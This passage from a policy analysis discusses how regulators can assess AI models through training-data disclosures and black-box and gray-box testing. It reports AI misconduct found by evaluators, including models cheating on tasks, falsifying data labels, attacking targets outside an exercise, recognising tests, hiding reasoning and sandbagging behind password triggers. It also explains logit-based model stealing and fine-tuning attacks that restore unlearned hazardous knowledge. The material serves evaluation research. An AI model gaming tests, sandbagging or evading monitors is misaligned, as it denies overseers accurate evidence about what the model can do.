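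Filters also vary in strength. *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

The EU's form would barely distinguish the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* from the unfiltered one, because they share the same main source, a public collection called DCLM, and fall in the same size band. A developer that uses only part of a large public data set must indicate its general approach to selecting that part, but a description such as "filtered for safety" might be enough. OpenAI uses much the same words for GPT-6 Astra's text. They could describe Anthropic's filter or the much more effective one in *Deep Ignorance*. To tell these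 two filters apart, a regulator needs the substantial level of detail, particularly the estimate of what got past the filter.

### Why data alone do not predict an ability

A regulator can learn more from a subject's absence from the training data than from its presence. A model probably can't recall a body of specialist knowledge unaided if the developer has thoroughly removed it from the data, but it may or may not have absorbed knowledge that was left in.

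Training data doesn't fully determine what a model can do, partly because capability also depends on scale. The Swiss AI Initiative published a single summary for its two Apertus models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The summary describes their training data but not how much more the larger model can do with it. Models also generalise, so a model may work out how to do something that no document in its training data explains. O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested whether models knew certain facts, and that knowledge depends more directly on training data than planning or problem-solving does.

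Synthetic data can carry traits that nobody would find by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins. The EU's form requires providers to name any model on the market that generated their synthetic data, and that name can therefore be more informative than a description of the data's content.

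Later training can change a model's behaviour with very little data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A regulator who saw "source code" in a training-data summary would have no reason to expect this. Predicting a model's ability raises the same difficulty. In the school mathematics result described earlier, a small amount of synthetic text greatly improved a small model's score.

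Descriptions of training data help a regulator choose what to test. For example, if a developer filtered virology out of the data, the regulator can check whether a search tool restores the model's ability to answer virology questions.

### What developers have published

OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's training data in 2020 but nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the change to growing competition. The EU's disclosure requirement did not reverse this change at first. After August 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models with only short passages about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found these passages far less detailed than the EU's form requires.

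Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They graded all five on 242 questions, giving one point, half a point or none for each, and weighted the important questions more heavily. They scored transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) separately from usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

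Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These grades assess the document, and nobody checked its answers against the training data. A developer with little to disclose can also score highly. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, scored 95% for usefulness, even though the form requires so little detail about licensed data that readers don't learn whose work was used.

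Most large developers published summaries only when enforcement was about to begin. OpenAI had a system card for GPT-5.5 by April 2026, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) dates from 29 July, four days before the AI Office could impose fines. By 7 August, 39 summaries were public, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which uses their grading method. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, perhaps partly because of the Commission's formal requests that August. The lab believes another 46 models should have a summary and don't, though it calls this count preliminary.

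The large companies' grades are mediocre. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, has an A+ for both.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries do contain some useful facts. Both companies name their crawlers, so website owners can block them. OpenAI discloses that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which could help the AI Office check whether the reported training compute includes the compute used to generate that data. Anthropic discloses that it used physical texts it had acquired and data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

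The form requires the domain names of crawled websites, but OpenAI and Anthropic both give categories instead. OpenAI's include "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's include mathematics sites, and it adds that the data include domains ending in .com, .org and .net. OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so its answer may include pages that someone else collected.

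In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, which publishes new versions periodically, but did not say which version they used. A rights holder who knew the version could check it for particular pages. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab could not tell from Anthropic's summaries which domains the company had scraped. The lab also found no mention of any of the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Some wording left it unclear whether a developer had done anything. Microsoft, for example, said that it "may" use certain methods to remove illegal content.

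In March 2025, major copyright holders complained that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice offered "no meaningful assistance" to those trying to enforce their rights against AI companies' crawlers (Fortune, 2025). The summaries published since then have done little to address this complaint.

### Developers' reasons for broad categories

Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* reports that developers officially cite technical complexity and an inability to trace every source as their reasons for not disclosing their training data. This is believable for old collections that have passed through many hands, but much less so for data gathered by a company's own crawler, which needs a site's address to fetch a page. OpenAI reports that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data against a list of domains known for piracy, which it could hardly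 do without knowing which domains the data came from.

Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold details of training data. A competitor could save money by copying a good selection of sources, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed disclosure could expose methods of selecting data. But the Commission wrote the form to allow for this. Developers can keep the proportions of their data mixture and the names of their licensors secret, and the domain list would not reveal how they filtered the pages.

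Génération-NT also points to the risk of lawsuits. A list of websites would help rights holders sue developers. This is a weak argument against this particular law, because one of the law's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights.

Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small open-source teams have managed to publish good summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair. The usefulness questions about crawled data did not apply to Apertus or Hugging Face's SmolLM3, presumably because their developers relied on collections that others had compiled. These developers had no long list of domains to publish and fewer secrets to protect.

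More detail would not necessarily make the summaries more useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A list of a million domains would help a publisher who could search it, but a safety regulator could not use it to determine how much hazardous biology remained in the data.

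If the AI Office needs more than the public form to check compliance, it can request further information about training data in confidence. Developers object mostly to publication. For a systemic-risk model, the office could ask which hazardous topics the developer filtered out, how much text the filter removed and how much it probably missed. A developer that has measured its filter will already have these figures.

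## What querying a model can establish

A regulator that doubts a developer's documents can query the model itself, which is called black-box testing. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can do this. Querying can prove that a model is able to do something harmful, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model won't do it, because a test covers thousands of prompts and a popular service answers many millions.

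### From a question to a result

A regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot helps people commit card fraud first has to define the failure precisely enough for someone to recognise it in an answer, for example "gives workable steps that the user did not supply". A badly worded definition can miss the harm. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes an AI agent with a rule to check usage before refuelling. The agent never broke this rule in the 181 runs where it applied, but in one of them it checked usage and then refuelled even though its own reading indicated that it shouldn't.

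The regulator needs prompts that resemble the queries it is worried about. Ordinary customers and fraudsters ask different things, so a low failure rate on one group's queries is weak evidence of a low rate on the other's. New prompts are more reliable than public test sets, which may be in the model's training data.

Next, the testers decide how persistently to query the model. They can ask once, or rephrase the request, try many times, hold a long conversation and give the model tools. A fraudster would persist, so a test with one blunt request per topic would understate the danger.

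Testers then have to score thousands of answers, and they often use another language model as the judge. Dobriban (2025) points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that this raises questions about reliability. If the judge misses one failure in five, the measured failure rate will be a fifth too low.

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

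Finally, the testers state how uncertain the result is. The usual margin of error, based on the normal distribution, can be inaccurate for tests with 100 items or fewer, according to research that Dobriban reviews. The formula also wrongly gives a margin of zero when a test finds no failures, so testers need a different calculation in that case.

### The bound from a clean test

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 3,000 prompts:

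(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The bound is therefore about 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 0.1%. At that rate, a service receiving ten million similar queries a day would produce about 10,000 failures daily.

| Prompts with no failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows per ten million similar queries |
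|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The first row uses the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Whether its bound is good enough depends on the harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found eight test suites large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

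The calculation assumes independent prompts, which testers can easily violate by running the same task several times. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* gives a case of 456 runs without a rule violation. The runs covered only 114 different tasks, so the bound is 2.6%. Treating all 456 as independent would give 0.66%, which is about four times too optimistic.

Testers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when these seem good enough, which can make an ordinary bound too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester looks. It limits the chance that the next session will produce a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate of this chance, from 1953, divides the number of failure types seen exactly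 once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions produced five such types, the estimate is 0.5%. Because a developer can fix or prepare for the failures it knows about, a bound on the chance of new ones is useful to a regulator.

Testers can also forecast rare failures by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, since a prompt that the model refuses 99 times may get one on the hundredth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. The method extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds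 of prompts as the testers.

### Why the bound covers only similar prompts

The conclusion of the 3,000-prompt example depends heavily on what counts as "similar". A failure rate depends on both the model and the particular set of prompts, and a small change in wording can alter it greatly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who had used only the second set of instructions would have reported a rate 30 times lower.

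Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar effect in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

Tests on ordinary prompts can miss failures that attackers cause deliberately, because attackers choose their prompts. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger phrase that appears in one of every billion ordinary prompts. A test with 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 0.0003% chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time. The test's 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate would still be correct for ordinary users, but it wouldn't limit how often this attacker succeeds.

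### What querying shows well

Querying works best for proving that an ability or a harmful behaviour exists. One answer is enough if the testers can reproduce it and an expert confirms that it would work. The UK institute, for example, did not need the weights to establish in its runs that Astra can write malicious code for an open-source project and create fake identities to deceive its developers, at least in a simulation.

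Querying also works well for detecting differences in treatment between groups. Testers can send pairs of prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as a job applicant's name. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the model recommends only the applicant from the first group 90 times, only the applicant from the second group 50 times, and treats both alike in the other 860. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 6.3. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the regulator has evidence of unequal treatment without knowing anything about the network.

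Querying can also show how a model has changed between versions, because testers can give both versions the same tasks. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and used an automated monitor to detect serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, although the monitor can be wrong and employees' tasks differ from customers'. However, Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

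Detecting rare behaviour takes large samples, even when comparing models. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the research task. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times as well, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and might have reported that the problem was gone.

### What querying shows badly

The absence of an ability is much harder to establish, because a more skilled team may succeed where the testers failed.

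Better testers help more here than more prompts. Kaur illustrates this with an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds shift towards "safe" by a factor of nine. A tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to get the same shift when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But a failed campaign provides no evidence if it would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models. These percentages are invented, and a regulator would have to learn the real ones by trying the testers' methods on models it already understands.

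Querying is a poor way to find out why a model behaves as it does. An unequal hiring recommendation, for example, may come from the training data or the system prompt. A tester can vary the prompt and compare the outputs, but the results are often consistent with several causes.

Clean results are even weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found mentions of being tested in Astra's written reasoning in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The absence of such mentions is also ambiguous. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests far less than GPT-5.5, which could mean that it noticed fewer of them or only that it wrote about them less.

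### What richer black-box access adds

Developers can make black-box tests much more informative without giving testers access to the model's internals. The most useful thing they can add is a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. When the ordinary model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knows the answer. If the helpful-only version tries to answer and gets it wrong, the model is more likely to lack the knowledge. METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for this sort of purpose. Results from such a version measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from it.

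Reasoning traces give some evidence about why a model acted as it did. In a group of runs that the UK institute selected because they were likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always covered which targets the exercise allowed, yet the model often attacked others. It is therefore unlikely that the model simply overlooked the limits. But traces are becoming less dependable. When OpenAI instructed models on how to write their reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 61% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, for traces of about 1,000 tokens. A model with this much control could leave out incriminating thoughts, so a clean trace is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

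Testing a model with the filters off, and then on, separates the model's behaviour from the product's, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so a test result for "the model" means little without specifying the form tested. Written instructions can also change behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 18.8% of the time. The rate was 8.0% when the model was given a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

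Versions saved during training help testers see when a behaviour appeared and can preserve evidence that later disappears. Throughout training, OpenAI tracked how often Astra's reasoning about oversight seemed to shape its behaviour, because a later version might stop writing such reasoning down.

### How long evaluators get

The time evaluators get varies widely, despite the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. METR's access to GPT-5 began four weeks before release, according to *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, while Apollo had three days with Astra. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute, which had tested Mythos 5, got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

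| Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Model with full reasoning traces; background information | Four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final and "railfree" versions; raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Near-final version; visible reasoning on two days | Three days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | None |

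Apollo's three days were enough for 30,000 runs of one task but left little time to respond to the results. When a model often suspects it is being tested, evaluators need to build a more realistic test, and three days is too short for that. Similarly, when OpenAI published the system card, the UK institute was still running experiments to find out whether Astra attacked outside targets only when it believed they were simulated.

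Charnock and colleagues note that longer access not only causes delay but also creates a risk that the developer may change the model while evaluators are working on it. Lack of access to an older model can also limit comparisons. Apollo had no reasoning traces for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of GPT-5.5 instead.

Without outside access, the public has only the developer's results. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek. The UK institute could not check that improvement before release.

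Access by agreement can also limit what evaluators publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The dispute over black-box audits

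Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give five reasons why querying is not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs for auditors to understand its general behavior from a sample. Auditors can't examine its parts separately. The results depend on which questions the auditors thought of, and a developer that knows the questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations inferred from inputs and outputs are often wrong. The tests also offer little help in fixing the problems they find.

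Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She accepts that black-box tests don't isolate components, explain decisions reliably or help much with repairs, but says that none of this is an auditor's job. In her view, an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, such as a health-care algorithm treating Black patients badly, and the engineers who fix the problem should find its cause. She rejects the objection about inputs because her audits use all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care about its underlying reasoning.

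O'Neil is right about legal questions that depend on outcomes. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Records can show whether such a tool rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men last year, and a theory of the network would add little. Because these records come from the company, O'Neil's method needs outside-the-box information as well as query access. With the records, the auditor no longer has to guess which inputs matter.

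That method doesn't carry over to a new general-purpose model, which has no history of use before release. Past data are a good guide to hiring because next year's applicants will probably resemble last year's, but they don't reliably predict the behavior of attackers, who look for inputs that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They are therefore right when the question is whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or contains a hidden trigger. The 0.1% bound is consistent with their claim, because it assumes that the prompts are independent and of the same kind as future queries.

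*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. How much more access a regulator needs depends on what it has to decide. It can establish that a chatbot gave users illegal instructions without knowing why. But if it orders the developer to reduce the risk, it also has to judge whether the fix worked. Casper and colleagues warn that training a model on the examples that exposed a flaw may leave the flaw in place. Repeating the same questions would then make the fix look successful, so the regulator needs at least new questions, and preferably evidence of what the developer changed.

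In the EU, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and Casper and colleagues are right that querying alone often can't supply a reliable one. O'Neil's reply that explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" is too sweeping, but it is a fair warning about the alternatives to querying, since Casper and colleagues describe the methods for reading a model's internals as imperfect and still under development.

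## What gray-box access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or only fails to show it. Developers can help by granting gray-box access to token probabilities, fine-tuning through an interface, activation readings, or safety filter responses. The weights stay on the developer's servers in every case, but each form of access gives away some information or lets outsiders do something risky with the model.

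### Token probabilities

An evaluator may see the probabilities of all possible next tokens or only of the few most likely ones. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) also describes scoring, in which the evaluator picks a token and the interface returns its probability at each position.

Suppose a bank's chatbot should always answer "no" when a customer asks to skip an identity check, but answers "yes" once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 960,000 of them to estimate that rate to within 20%, because the sample must include nearly 100 of the rare ones. If the evaluator can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, they can read the rate, 0.0001, from a single query.

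Estimating the probability of a longer answer takes more work. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 make a sentence with a probability of 0.0001. But a model can phrase the same bad advice in thousands of ways, so adding up the probabilities of the wordings the evaluator thought of gives only a lower bound on the probability that the model gives that advice.

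Reasoning models are even harder to evaluate, because the probability of "yes" depends on the text the model generates before answering. If the model answers "yes" only after a line of reasoning that appears once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who reads the final probabilities in 100 runs will almost certainly miss this behavior.

Many products also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, and a lower temperature favours the likelier tokens. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, halving the temperature squares the odds, so odds of 1 in 10,000 become 1 in 100 million. An evaluator who doesn't know the temperature can therefore misestimate the odds by a factor of 10,000.

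Reading one prompt's probabilities doesn't help much when the bad output comes from a rare prompt. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) considers a model that always picks its top-scoring token, so each prompt either triggers the bad output or doesn't. Randomly sampled prompts can't distinguish a rate of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20, because in both cases the sample will almost always contain no bad outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates such rates in stages. It scores each prompt, perhaps by how close the bad token comes to the top, and estimates what share of the prompts at each level reach the next. If one in ten does so at each of ten levels, the rate is 10^-10. The model's answers alone would not be enough for this, since they don't show how close it came to giving a different one.

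Evaluators can also use token probabilities to calculate a model's loss on texts they choose, such as a set of virology papers. The loss on those papers is a much better guide to the model's knowledge of virology than its overall loss.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

The main drawback for the developer is that output scores contain information about the network's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to work out the width of closed models.

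A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, the hidden state (1, 0) might give the scores (2, 1, 0, 3), and (0, 1) might give (1, 1, 4, 0). Any other hidden state gives a combination of these two lists. For instance, (2, 1) gives twice the first plus the second, which is (5, 3, 4, 6). Someone who sees only the scores will notice that every list after the second is a combination of the first two, and can conclude that the width is two.

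The same reasoning works for large models. Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts to Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each of the first 2,048 or so responses added a new dimension, and later responses added only rounding error. The method came within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model used only 757 dimensions.

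Commercial interfaces returned scores for only a few top tokens, but they also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising different tokens in turn. They found the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. For two smaller OpenAI models, they recovered the entire last layer for under $20, up to a mathematical transformation that outputs can't reveal. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) finds that the scores can also reveal certain bottlenecks one layer deeper.

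Knowing a model's width gives a competitor some information about a secret design, and it also helps a regulator check a declared parameter count. A conventional dense model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. With a width of 8,192, that gives 32 billion parameters for 40 layers and 97 billion for 120. A regulator would have reason to question a declared count of 5 billion, but couldn't tell 50 billion from 80 billion without knowing the number of layers. The check is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which can add parameters without becoming wider.

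After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The changes protect the developers' designs but also make the check harder for anyone with only a customer account. A regulator that wants full output scores will probably have to ask the developers for them.

### Fine-tuning through an interface

With gray-box access, an evaluator can send training examples to the developer, have the developer's servers train a copy of the model on them, and query the trained copy. This helps show whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it.

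*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers had used eight methods to train nearly all of them to "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*, for the best version from four of the methods. Guessing scores about 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

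| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the first method had removed almost all the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought most of it back within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. That is too little training to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained. The last method held up better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often couldn't write fluently. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of such attacks, therefore measures a model's general usefulness as well as its harmfulness.

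The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. That number fell to 60 against a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might bring out, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, and all the models came from one small model.

The comparison probably understates the gap between fine-tuning and ordinary querying, because two of the five prompt attacks found their prompts using gradients, which an evaluator with black-box access wouldn't have.

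By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far longer fine-tuning, because they had never learned the material. A regulator could use this difference to test a developer's claim that it filtered a subject out of the training data. If a few dozen examples restore the ability, the claim is doubtful.

The developer has to pay for the training and accept any examples the evaluator sends, including harmful ones that its filters would normally reject. The training also leaves a less safe version of the model on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluator's data and methods could help attackers if they leaked.

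### Readings of activations

An evaluator with gray-box access receives some of the numbers that the network computes between input and output. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces about 655,000 of these numbers per token, even counting only one list of 8,192 per layer.

Evaluators usually interpret a model's activations with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted number and adds up the results. To build a probe for deception, an evaluator runs the model on honest and dishonest statements and fits the numbers so that the total is high for the dishonest ones. The evaluator can then apply the probe during a test and look for high totals where the text seems innocent. A high total may still reflect something else the dishonest examples had in common, such as their tone.

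An evaluator may also be able to change activations. It can switch off part of the network to see what stops working, or add a fixed pattern that pushes the model towards, say, honesty. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report for the British think tank RUSI, lists reading and changing internals as separate types of access. The distinction is useful because an evaluator can have either type without the other. Bucknall and Trager point out that an evaluator can switch off a component without seeing its values.

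Raw activations reveal the model's width, and a full set also reveals the number of layers. Developers can avoid much of this disclosure by running the probe themselves and returning only the total.

### Responses of safety filters

The evaluator sees the verdicts of the filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Suppose a product refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. From the verdicts, the evaluator learns that the filter blocked 950 and the model refused 40 of the remaining 50. An attacker who bypassed the filter might therefore succeed one time in five rather than one in a hundred. This estimate assumes that the model would refuse the blocked requests at the same rate as the others. It might refuse more of them, since filters tend to catch the most blatant requests. The evaluator can check by repeating the test with the filter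 off.

Some filters produce a verdict and a score that shows how close a request came to getting through. An attacker who saw the scores could reword a request step by step until it passed, so developers have good reason to keep the scores from the public.

### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed one way for evaluators to run operations on a model that stays with its developer. Outside researchers could upload a tool that automates their analysis, and the developer could run it and send back the results.

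In the deception probe example, the evaluator submits the probe and 100,000 prompts, and gets back 100,000 totals. At four bytes each, these take up 400 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer can therefore cap the size of the results so that nobody could copy the weights out through them. The cap wouldn't protect secrets as small as the model's width, which is a single number.

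Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, then recommended a "research API" with output scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, more information about the model, and families of related models that differ in size or training. They also wanted old versions to stay available, because researchers can't repeat a test on a model that is no longer available. For more sensitive work, they mention a proposal for evaluators to write their code against a mock version of the system and for the developer to run it on the real one.

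In interviews, researchers disagreed about how much work on a model's internals could be done remotely. One thought an evaluator could map where a computation takes place without seeing the numbers involved. Another thought any service that allowed this would reveal much of the model's architecture.

Gray-box access is technically feasible, at least for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a service that lets researchers choose which internal values to read or change. It runs the experiment on a shared server and returns the results, so researchers don't have to store the model or own the hardware to run it. But the weights of these models are already public, so the service doesn't test whether a developer would trust outsiders with this kind of access to a closed model.

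Developers have begun to test, on a small scale, evaluations in which each side keeps its material secret from the other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced one such evaluation of a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a US AI-auditing non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model inside secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but only on GPT-2 and public data.

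Hiding the prompts addresses a sticking point in the Commission's talks with Anthropic over Mythos. But the evaluators in the Gemini trial only sent prompts and read answers, and the model was far from Google's most capable. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial in which outsiders examined the internals of a leading closed model.

### Experiments that compare kinds of access

Researchers can measure how much deeper access helps by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams with different access looked for an objective that the company's researchers had trained a model to conceal. Three found it, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill.

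*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, which was to find models that sandbag, or hide their ability during a test. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations.

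The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. A deception probe flagged one of them, but it also raised false alarms about honest models, and the investigators couldn't tell which signals to trust.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But training also improved some honest models, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on examples from other tests didn't work.

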